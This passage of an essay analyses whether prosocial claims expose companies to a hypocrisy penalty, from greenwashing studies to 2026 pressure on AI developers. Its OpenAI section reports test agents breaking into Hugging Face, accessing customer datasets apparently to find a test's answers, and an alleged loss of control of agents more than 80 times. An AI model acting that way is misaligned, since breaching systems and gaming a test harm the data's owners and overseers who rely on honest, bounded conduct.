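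The fourth study comes closest to comparing a broken promise with no promise. It added "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behavior but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. People judged them no more harshly than characters who did the same thing and had never criticized anyone. In the fifth study, hypocrites who confessed to a different but equally serious wrong were not judged as leniently. A confession seems to help only if it corrects the false impression that the speaker avoids the behavior they condemn.

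This suggests that the more a company's pledge misleads people, the more dangerous it is to the company. An oil company that sets a climate goal for 2040 and says plainly that it is still drilling should face a smaller penalty than one whose advertisements show only wind turbines.

But a corporate promise differs somewhat from the behavior in these stories. Most companies describe their own conduct without condemning anyone else's, and people in the third study judged false statements of that kind less harshly. A promise also concerns the future. A company that sincerely plans to halve its emissions but fails because a new technology doesn't work has not sent a false signal.

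People may see a broken promise as hypocritical even if the company made it sincerely. *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy* (Wagner, Korschun and Troebs) describes how companies can seem hypocritical through either deception or mere inconsistency. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* (O'Connor, Effron and Lucas) discusses a rival theory in which hypocrites are people who enjoy moral benefits they don't deserve. On that theory, a company that won praise for a pledge and then missed it could look hypocritical even if the pledge was sincere.

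### Experiments with companies

Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) found that people saw a company as more hypocritical when its statement about social responsibility came before the conduct that contradicted it than when the statement came afterward. This may help explain why boycotted companies are willing to put out more good news, as McDonnell and King found, since a company that speaks after the bad news is at least not breaking its word.

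*Calls to Action* (Lewin and Warren, 2023) studied both what people think of a company's hypocrisy and what they might do about it. In the study, 186 business students read several pages of a social responsibility report from Nova Inc., an invented healthcare company. The report showed either improving or worsening trends in areas such as carbon emissions and charitable giving. Half the students also read a news article accusing Nova of destroying natural habitats and failing to give employees adequate health coverage. The students then wrote a tweet about Nova, which counted as a "call to action" if it urged other people to act against the company, for example by signing a petition. They also said how much of their retirement savings they would invest in Nova and how interested they were in its internships and products.

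| What students read | Tweets with a call to action | Savings invested | Interest in an internship (1–7) | Interest in buying (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good report | 2% | 9% | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Bad report | 9% | 6% | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Good report, bad news | 35% | 7% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Bad report, bad news | 2% | 3% | 2.8 | 2.8 |

When the news contradicted a good report, 35 percent of students called on others to act, compared with 2 percent when the report was as bad as the news. But the first group was no less willing than the second to invest in Nova, work there or buy its products. Apparent hypocrisy therefore matters more for activist pressure than for sales.

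The size of the gap is very uncertain, because each group had only about 46 students, so 2 percent is about one student. Lewin and Warren estimate that the contradiction made the odds of a call to action about 14 times as high, but their standard error is consistent with anything from less than 2 times to more than 120 times.

This experiment also lacks the most useful comparison, a company that published no report. An earlier experiment in the same paper comes closer, because some students, at a different campus, read only the news article. About 12 of those 55 students (22 percent) called for action in their tweets, against 16 of the 46 who read a good report contradicted by bad news, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the good report may have done Nova little harm. The more striking result is that few students called for action when Nova had admitted its poor record, which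 resembles the forgiveness that Jordan and colleagues found for honest hypocrites.

### When a good image fails

Rhee and Haunschild's *The Liability of Good Reputation* (2006) used recalls in the American car industry between 1975 and 1999 to test whether a good reputation helps or hurts a company when its product is defective. Highly reputed carmakers suffered a larger market penalty than others. Rhee and Haunschild argue that a defect violates buyers' expectations more when the maker is known for quality. The penalty was smaller for carmakers that had few equally reputed substitutes, and for specialists with a focused product identity.

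This is hard to reconcile with Minor's finding that companies with high product ratings lost less after a recall. Car buyers may have had unusually high expectations, or may have found it unusually easy to switch brands. Either way, the car recalls are only indirect evidence of a hypocrisy penalty, because a reputation for quality is not a promise.

A change of name is closer to a claim. *Surfing the Green Wave* (Latino, 2023) studied companies that adopted names suggesting environmental virtue. Share prices rose on the announcement only for companies that were not involved in green activities at the time. Over a longer period, those companies' shares performed much worse than expected if their business did not come to match the name. Investors seem to have rewarded the claim at first and later punished companies that did not live up to it, although companies that rename themselves to follow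 a fashion may also be badly run in other ways.

The largest body of evidence comes from accusations by nongovernmental organizations (NGOs), such as Greenpeace, that companies overstate their virtue. *The Value of NGO Activism* (Brendel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,211 of these accusations against 286 listed companies between 2011 and 2022. Over the three days around an accusation, the company's shares fell by an average of 0.34 percent relative to the market, or $68 million for a company worth $20 billion. The drop was about 0.6 percentage points larger for accusations about environmental issues that were likely to affect the company's finances. For comparison, earlier research found a 1.58 percent drop after news that a company faced charges for violating environmental regulations.

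Accused companies also changed their behavior. Brendel and colleagues found that companies accused of misleading climate claims cut their direct emissions per dollar of revenue by 8 to 9 percent relative to companies of similar size and emissions in the same industry. Their emissions from purchased energy, measured the same way, fell by 10 to 11 percent. The cut in direct emissions had faded by the second year after the accusation, but the cut in purchased-energy emissions lasted. Both cuts were concentrated in companies with many shareholders subject to stewardship codes, which encourage investors to monitor the companies they own, so some of the pressure may have come from investors.

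In an earlier abstract of *The Value of NGO Activism*, Brendel and colleagues concluded that companies had cut their direct emissions by moving them to their suppliers. In the July 2026 version, they find no statistical evidence of such a shift.

These results show that an accusation of hypocrisy can hurt a company, but not how much of the harm comes from the hypocrisy. Investors often learn from an accusation both that a company behaves worse than they thought and that it misled people. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with similar accusations against companies that had never claimed to be better. Only 13.8 percent of the accusations were about conduct that contradicted a public promise, such as financing a new coal plant after a net-zero pledge. More than half concerned messages to consumers, such as labels and advertisements. Brendel and colleagues did not check whether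 the accusations were justified, though they found only one defamation suit against an NGO over them.

NGO campaigns may harm managers personally. Selmani Herab (2025), in *The Role of Non-Governmental Organisations in Corporate Governance*, examined more than 30,000 campaigns against American companies and found that chief executives of targeted companies were 11 percent more likely to lose their jobs and that total executive pay was 3 percent lower. But these campaigns covered complaints of every kind, so executives whose companies had promised nothing might suffer just as much.

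The share price evidence is also mixed. Wettengel (2024) reports in *Active financial supervision key lever against greenwashing* that the campaign group Finance Watch Germany examined 90 greenwashing incidents at 41 listed companies. The group found that share prices fell only after financial supervisors intervened.

### Missed climate targets

The NGO data leave out companies that broke a promise without anyone complaining. Lu, Kim and Jiang's *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* avoids that problem by starting with the promises and following 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets for 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 failed, and 320 published no outcome that the researchers could find.

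*How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when that year arrived. The airline had instead set new targets to roughly halve its carbon emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

Lu and colleagues found almost no public reaction to the failures. None of the 88 companies that missed their targets issued a press release about it. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of them, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the shortfall. The news media covered three of the failures and none of the disappeared targets. On average, failing had no significant effect on share prices, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or environmental scores. There were too few failures to rule out a small penalty, but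 there was no sign of a large one. Announcing a new target, however, brought companies wide coverage and approval from rating agencies.

The three companies whose missed emissions targets reached the news had all admitted missing them. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets* identifies the companies as FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. After the coverage, shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell relative to the market, and both companies later received shareholder proposals on environmental issues. These are only two cases, and other news may have affected the shares.

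Honesty protected Nova in the experiment but seems to have hurt FedEx and Kraft Heinz. This is probably because Lewin and Warren's students read the bad news whether or not Nova had admitted its record, while reporters may have found out about FedEx and Kraft Heinz from the companies' own admissions. A company gains from confessing if people will learn the truth anyway, but it may do better to say nothing if nobody is checking.

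### When does a promise pay?

A company deciding whether to make a promise can compare what it expects to gain with what it expects to lose. The promise pays if:

benefit > chance of breaking it × chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose a promise would bring in $2 million, the company has a 30 percent chance of breaking it, and outsiders would notice a broken promise 20 percent of the time. The company then has a 6 percent chance of being caught breaking the promise, so staying silent is better only if the penalty would exceed about $33 million.

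The climate targets suggest that the chance of being caught can be much lower than that. Lu told Trellis that almost two-thirds of the companies whose absolute targets (targets for total emissions) had disappeared had missed them. If the same was true of all the disappeared targets, about 300 of the 1,041 companies, or 29 percent, broke their promises. The news media reported three of those cases, or 1 percent. If a company has a 30 percent chance of breaking its promise and a 1 percent chance of being caught if it does, the penalty would have to exceed about $670 million to outweigh a benefit of $2 million.

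If determined critics would catch a famous company's broken promise 80 percent of the time, a penalty of just over $8 million is enough to make silence better. So a promise with almost no expected cost for an obscure company can be worse than silence for a prominent one, even if the public would punish both equally once it found out.

The penalty in the formula should include only the extra punishment due to the promise. If a chemical leak would cost a company that had made no promise $50 million and a company that had promised to prevent leaks $60 million, the hypocrisy penalty is $10 million. With the same chances as before, that adds an expected cost of $0.6 million, so the promise is still worth making.

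But a promise also gives activists a standard to check the company against, which can make outsiders more likely to notice the leak. Suppose they would notice 10 percent of leaks at the silent company and 20 percent at the company that made the promise. The silent company's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × $50 million, or $1.5 million. The promising company's is 0.3 × 0.2 × $60 million, or $3.6 million. The promise now costs $2.1 million, slightly more than it brings in, and most of that cost comes from the extra scrutiny. The liability view could therefore be right about exposure even if the hypocrisy penalty is small.

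The calculation changes again if promising helps a company behave better. Managers who have publicly promised to prevent leaks may spend more on maintenance, which reduces the chance of a leak to hide.

### Keeping quiet about good deeds

Some companies avoid making promises and also stay silent about good things they have already done. In *Strategic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2017) used the Dow Jones Sustainability Index to study companies that withheld their certification status. They interpret the silence as a way to avoid looking hypocritical. A company that advertises its place in the index invites people to look for conduct that contradicts it, which even a well-run company may have.

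Greenhushing seems to be fairly common. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum report that nearly a quarter of 1,200 companies did not disclose their science-based emissions targets. The paper also models why the companies that do the most might say less. In the model, outsiders can't see whether a company manages sustainability well, so they start with a guess based on how many initiatives it has. The more the company publicizes itself, the more likely they are to investigate, and an investigation can go badly even for a well-run company.

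Suppose an investigation gives a good verdict on 90 percent of well-run companies and 45 percent of badly run ones. If outsiders think there is a 30 percent chance that a company is well run, and it is, an investigation raises their estimate to 42 percent on average. If they already think the chance is 90 percent, their estimate rises to only about 91.5 percent on average. A good verdict would raise their estimate to 95 percent, but a bad one would cut it to 62 percent. The respected company has little to gain from more publicity, which costs money.

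In this model, a well-run company always gains a little from scrutiny on average, so it never has a reason to hide completely. It talks less because people already believe in it, a milder explanation than fear of attack.

The same paper tested the idea on 1,512 companies around the world between 2003 and 2022. Reporting rose with internal sustainability activity up to a point, then fell. Companies with strong reputations reached that point sooner. This pattern fits strategic silence, but it doesn't prove that companies deliberately hid anything. A company with dozens of programs might simply not publicize them all.

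Accusations may also discourage companies from disclosing information. In *The Value of NGOs in ESG*, an earlier version of their research, Brendel, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that companies disclosed less environmental information after NGOs accused them of misleading environmental claims. The abstract of the July 2026 version no longer includes this result, so the finding deserves less weight than those on share prices and emissions.

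Most large companies still make promises. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, compared with 34 percent of those in the Russell 3000, a much broader index of American companies. Many of these targets are at risk of being missed. The most visible companies should have the most to fear from breaking a promise, so those that set targets either expect large benefits or doubt that anyone will hold them to account.

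### Do worse companies escape?

In the Jotwell review, Gilad worries that irresponsible companies face little pressure to improve. Strategic silence adds to this worry. If companies see that speaking up attracts critics, they may stop making commitments, leaving the public with fewer standards to hold them to. Carlos and Lewis warned on a London School of Economics blog that monitoring companies too aggressively could "stifle the very practices" that activists want to encourage. Silence also deprives other companies of an example. Lewis told the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability that sustainable practices "really take off" when a prominent company such as Walmart adopts them.

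One reply is that many of the companies activists accuse of hypocrisy are not especially responsible. Brendel and colleagues found that NGOs were more likely to accuse oil and gas companies, and that accusations about climate claims became more likely as a company's emissions rose relative to its revenue.

But every company in that comparison had published a sustainability report, so we can learn little from it about polluters that keep quiet. A company that makes no claims can't be accused of making false ones. Mirova's *What You See Is Not What You Get*, an investment firm's summary of an academic paper on large European companies, also gives Gilad some support. It reports that large companies with high environmental, social and governance scores faced the most greenwashing accusations, based on 417 cases between 2015 and 2023. As with other ratings, though, the high scores may reflect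 good reporting more than good conduct.

Polluters that make no prominent prosocial claims can still face other kinds of pressure. In the study by Rehbein and colleagues, for instance, companies with bad human rights records drew more shareholder resolutions. A campaign can also lead the target's competitors to improve, but the worst performers, the companies Gilad was worried about, showed no clear improvement in Amer and Bonardi's British data.

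Punishing false claims can also help responsible companies. Customers can't rely on labels to identify a cleaner company if every company makes the same claim. Brendel and colleagues argue that misleading claims weaken the incentive customers give companies to improve. An honest company may therefore gain when an NGO exposes a dishonest competitor, as long as the public doesn't conclude that all such claims are false.

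Disclosure rules could reduce the advantage of silence, depending on which companies they cover. Lu and colleagues suggest fixed dates for announcing the results of emissions targets, like the dates on which companies announce their earnings. Fixed dates would make it harder to drop a target quietly, but they would apply only to companies that had set one, and some might respond by setting none. Requiring every large company to publish its emissions would also cover those that had promised nothing.

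## Which AI developers have been pressed, and on what grounds

Activists and governments pressured Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in 2025 and 2026. Of the five, Anthropic has done the most to build its identity on safety. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, primarily because they felt that OpenAI's leaders weren't taking AI safety seriously enough. Anthropic links its legal structure to its commitment to safety on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' returns against its public purpose of developing AI responsibly.

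Its rivals make safety claims too. OpenAI, for example, began as a nonprofit with a public mission and has assured people that its safeguards are strong, so critics can also accuse it of breaking promises. Other criticisms don't depend on what a company has claimed. Critics can object to harm it has already caused, or argue that its technology is too dangerous to build even if it hasn't hurt anyone yet.

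### The main campaigns, lawsuits and protests

| Date | Company | Challenger | Demand | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI | Nonprofit, labor and philanthropic leaders | A state investigation of its change of corporate structure | Broken promise |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind | PauseAI | Publish promised safety information | Broken promise |
| August 2025 | Meta and others | 44 state attorneys general | Protect children from sexualized chatbots | Actual harm |
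| September 2025 | Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Hunger strikers | Stop or pause the race to more powerful AI | Danger of the technology |
| January 2026 | xAI | California's attorney general | Stop its chatbot making sexual images of people without consent | Actual harm |
| From February 2026 | Anthropic | US government | Allow any lawful use of its models | Limits on military use |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Florida's attorney general | Hold the company and its chief executive liable | Actual harm and deception |
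| After July 2026 | OpenAI | Coalition of attorneys general | Disclose more about a security breach | Actual harm |
| November 12, 2026 | All five | Public Citizen and other nonprofits | Stop developing the most advanced models | Danger of the technology |
| November 16, 2026 | OpenAI | California's attorney general | End unsafe testing and pay penalties | Actual harm and deception |
| November 18, 2026 | Anthropic | Center for AI Safety and other signers | Reject the company's "attempt to amass power" | Broken promise and danger |
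| November 19, 2026 | Anthropic | Protesters in San Francisco | Ban recursive self-improvement | Danger of the technology |
| November 19, 2026 | Anthropic | Protesters in New York | Freeze AI development and refuse a bailout | Economic and social harm |
| From November 23, 2026 | Anthropic | Elliot Callender, a hunger striker | Stop developing AI | Danger of the technology |

The table covers Anthropic and OpenAI much more fully than the other three companies, so the number of rows doesn't measure how much pressure each one faced. The grounds for that pressure are more informative. Among the cases where challengers targeted Anthropic alone, only the November 18 statement rests mainly on the company's own claims.

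Private politics, in Baron's sense, does not rely on law or government, so it excludes lawsuits and government orders. State officials have mostly pursued OpenAI, while the protesters of November 2026 went to Anthropic. Which company looks more exposed therefore depends partly on whether we count attorneys general as well as activists.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The best evidence that safety claims attract pressure is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter that appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organized it. In their introduction, the organizers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They say they chose Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation for commercial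 and political gain.

The signers accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the more specific charges that CAIS added. CAIS said that Anthropic presents RSI to investors as a core advantage and has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. It also said that in February Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out safeguards for its models as they become more capable, by dropping its commitments to pause even if rivals didn't.

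A company that had made no safety pledges could join the same race and lobby against the same bills, but nobody could accuse it of weakening them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, made a similar complaint about the February change, saying Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Khlaaf had already objected that Anthropic's safety policies focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm chatbots can do now.

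OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned about AI while building it. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, points out that CAIS had earlier persuaded the heads of both companies to sign a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The 2026 statement names only Anthropic.

Some signers have explained at greater length why they single out Anthropic. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she answers people who ask why she attacks Anthropic when other AI companies are worse. She argues that Anthropic does the same harm as its rivals by trying to build superintelligence, and more harm by persuading people that somebody can build it safely. She thinks its safety claims would be harmful even if the company sincerely believed them and kept every promise, so her argument is not quite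 an accusation of hypocrisy.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judges Anthropic by its leaders' stated beliefs. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, published under the name So8res (2026), he argues that anyone who chooses to build such a dangerous technology because they think they will do it more safely than others takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that make the race seem necessary. His argument closely resembles King and McDonnell's idea that claims raise expectations.

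About 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and several leaders of the PauseAI groups. But they had different reasons for signing. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants to build AI as fast as possible, has shown little interest in whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises. Dellinger explains that Verdon worries the company will use regulation to force safety requirements on everyone else. Verdon would see Anthropic as a bigger threat if it campaigned successfully for strict safety laws.

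Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, also signed. According to Dellinger, he had quit xAI more than a year earlier to set up a firm that invests in AI safety research, and xAI's owner, SpaceX, rents a data center to Anthropic. These facts suggest that his signature was not an attack by a competitor. Gary Marcus, another signer and a prominent skeptic about current AI models, said his concerns were not limited to Anthropic. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how many people object to broken promises in particular.

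Anthropic argues that a careful company can influence others only if it is among the leaders. A spokesperson told Nolan that it had tried to create a "race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be safe, and that it remained true to its vision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the phrase in October. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, was unhappy about draft legislation that Anthropic had secretly circulated to lawmakers. When Calvin asked why anyone should trust the company, Amodei replied that a responsible developer at the frontier raises the standard for the industry. This could justify developing frontier AI, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic weakened a pledge that others might have copied.

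### Protests and a hunger strike

On November 19, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Nolan reported more than 100 people, and AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reported around a hundred. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns, was among them.

The protesters' main complaint was about recursive self-improvement (RSI), not a broken promise. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon (2026) describes the primary demand as a government ban on RSI, a voluntary halt by AI companies, or both. Raemon thought that Anthropic's staff were far too confident that they could manage RSI safely, that the company was supporting inadequate regulation, and that OpenAI would be less interested in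 RSI if Anthropic were less interested too. This last point is a practical reason to target an influential company regardless of its promises, because a change there might spread to its competitors.

Some protesters appealed to Anthropic's past commitments. *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a sign that read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". Other signs called for regulating or freezing AI in general.

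In New York the same day, demonstrators gathered outside the Nasdaq stock exchange, where Anthropic's executives were ringing the opening bell. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) lists climate, health, socialist and community groups among the participants. Police made several arrests. James Inniss of New York Communities for Change feared that a collapse of the AI boom would damage pension funds. Others objected to hospitals replacing staff with AI, to the technology's effects on the climate and to government surveillance. Almost all these complaints would apply equally to Google or Meta, and one speaker belonged to QuitGPT, a campaign whose name refers to OpenAI's chatbot. The share offering gave the groups an occasion to protest against the whole industry.

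Four days later, a 22-year-old named Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Callender wanted the company to stop pursuing RSI, stop training and developing AI altogether, and put at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Callender also wanted every Anthropic product to carry a message titled "AI might kill everyone". A second person joined on the second day, and several others sat with them at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. The strike reached its tenth day on December 2, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

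No AI company is likely to accept those terms, so the strike's main value to the cause is probably publicity. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes Callender as saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if the strike had to last more than 40 days. That threat should work better against a company that depends on a caring image. But Callender named OpenAI as the next target, and had demonstrated against both companies earlier in the year.

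Hunger strikers in 2025 also targeted more than one company. Guido Reichstadter fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic's offices, while others held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. The choice of Google DeepMind suggests that activists did not pick targets only for their safety branding.

### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI faces the most serious legal challenge of any of the five companies over a specific event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

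Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. The lawsuit fits the view that challengers respond to harm, since the investigation followed an actual attack. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. The complaint alleges that the company publicly disclosed only 27 incidents but admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta contrasts OpenAI's assurances of strong safeguards with its alleged disregard for its own policies (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

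This part of the case depends on prosocial claims. If OpenAI had never discussed its safety practices, Bonta would have a much harder time arguing that the company had deceived anyone about them, although he could still claim that its testing was a public nuisance. So safety claims can create legal exposure even for a company that doesn't make safety central to its identity.

Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. His more important demands are probably for court orders to stop the alleged practices, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from those practices.

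Other state officials have focused on OpenAI. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, before the Hugging Face attack (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). The state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). After the attack, a coalition of attorneys general demanded more openness about OpenAI's testing (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

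In 2025, nonprofit, labor and philanthropic leaders petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to investigate OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business worth billions of dollars. techyes' *A new petition against OpenAI has been filed to the California AG* describes the 29-page petition, which accused the company of abandoning its charitable obligations and letting private interests profit from something it had promised as a public good. This petition comes closest to the complaints against Anthropic because it also accused a company of breaking a promise, although OpenAI's promise was about whom it would serve rather than how safely it would build AI.

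OpenAI, like Anthropic's supporters, can complain of unequal treatment. A spokesperson said California's lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company had identified.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Activists have also accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise. In June 2025, the campaign group PauseAI protested outside its London office, saying Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety information it had promised to publish.

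The pressure on Meta and xAI has mostly concerned harm. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies about chatbots having sexualized conversations with children. In January 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into sexual images of women and children that people had made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Both companies attracted this attention without a reputation for safety. Bonta has pursued both xAI and OpenAI, which suggests that he, at least, chooses targets mainly for what their products have done.

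On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued all five developers, naming Google as responsible for DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division as responsible for xAI (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The plaintiffs cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Such warnings can therefore become evidence against a company even if it doesn't claim to be safer than its rivals.

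### Signs of a halo

Until recently, critics seem to have treated Anthropic more gently than OpenAI. Fortune (2026) observed in September that several researchers had publicly resigned from AI companies with warnings about safety, but that most of the public criticism had been aimed at OpenAI. Even Coxon, who thought neither company was acting responsibly, wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilization, whereas Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

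Tadepalli thought the San Francisco protest was still "way too friendly to Anthropic". The protesters carried signs with jokes only insiders would understand, and appealed to the company's conscience. One speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took back the microphone to explain that this meant shutting down recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli worried that reporters would see the event as a quarrel among insiders and that the public would miss how urgent the issue was.

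We would expect this if a good reputation softens attacks without preventing them. The protesters assumed that Anthropic meant well, which is consistent with Godfrey's theory that people give a well-regarded firm the benefit of the doubt. However, they may also have been polite for a tactical reason. Tadepalli considers the possibility that the organizers were trying to win over employees who already worried about RSI, whom a harsher message might have driven away.

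Some groups may hold back from criticizing Anthropic because they depend on it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said that numerous AI safety groups privately agreed with the MisAnthropic Statement but felt they couldn't sign it without risking relationships or future funding. Their silence would protect Anthropic even if they no longer admired it. This resembles Odziemkowska and McDonnell's finding that cooperation with one environmental group reduces a firm's conflict with others, except that these groups would be silent partly because of money. Hendrycks organized the statement, so he has an interest in suggesting that its support was wider than the list of signatories, and none of the groups is obliged to confirm his account.

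The friendliness has limits. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This judgment is about the danger of Anthropic's work, and people could make it about whichever company they thought was ahead.

### The government objects to Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic has also faced pressure from people who think it is too cautious. The company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because those purposes could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

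Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely agreed with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation. By late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The government objected to Anthropic's insistence on its restrictions, not to a broken promise, so hypocrisy can't explain the dispute. The government acted more like the hedge funds that target socially responsible firms because they object to the responsible conduct itself. A company that had quietly refused the same uses would still have denied the government what it wanted, but it might have avoided a public fight. The district court's finding of retaliation for speech suggests that Anthropic's public position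 mattered as well as its refusal.

*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus as warning that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". "Disproportionate" implies that Anthropic might face government action that its rivals would not. Anthropic also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that some customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

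Companies have good legal reason to mention in a prospectus every risk that might later upset investors, and Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely warn that policy changes could affect their business, especially if they work for the government. The warning therefore shows that Anthropic considered the risk worth disclosing, but not that the risk is larger than at other companies. The Pentagon dispute is stronger evidence because it had already happened.

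### Other reasons to choose Anthropic

The share offering is the most obvious alternative explanation for the pressure on Anthropic in November. CAIS published its statement the day before trading began, and both protests took place the next day. A company selling shares needs investors' confidence and attracts reporters from around the world, so activists would have had a reason to act that week even if Anthropic had never mentioned safety.

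The offering can't explain all of the pressure on Anthropic, though. CAIS criticized the company's weaker commitments in the spring, in a newsletter titled *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*. It described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which encourages companies to loosen them further. Coxon resigned in September, when the offering was still only possible. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* shows that the company was already having to defend its safety record that month. The timing of the offering probably explains why so much pressure arrived in one week better than it explains why Anthropic's critics were angry.

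Anthropic's market position is another explanation. Investors valued the company at about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Davis reports that it had also disclosed in a filing that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against RSI. Someone who wanted to stop RSI would naturally target a company that had just announced how close it was. They would be choosing Anthropic for its conduct and the danger involved, which would make sense even if its public image were no better than xAI's.

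Location partly explains the difference between the five companies. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, where CAIS and many AI safety campaigners also work. According to Tadepalli, the organizers planned the protest there only a couple of days in advance, which would be harder in a city with few supporters. But OpenAI is also based in San Francisco, so location doesn't explain why activists would choose Anthropic over OpenAI.

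Personal ties between activists and a company's staff could either reduce or increase the pressure on it. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Tadepalli quotes a protester named Hu as saying, "It's conflicting because we actually like these people." Such ties make people reluctant to attack, but they also give activists reason to think an attack might work. Raemon urged Anthropic's employees to spend their time arguing with their leaders or lobbying politicians for laws to stop RSI. An appeal like that is more promising at a company whose staff share the activists' fears. Anthropic may therefore look like what Baron and Diermeier call a soft target, as much because of its hiring as its advertising.

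Amodei may be harder to persuade. According to a *New York Times* essay that Tadepalli quotes, some employees asked whether Anthropic should stop training better models even if its competitors continued. Amodei rejected the idea and urged them to stop listening to outside activists.

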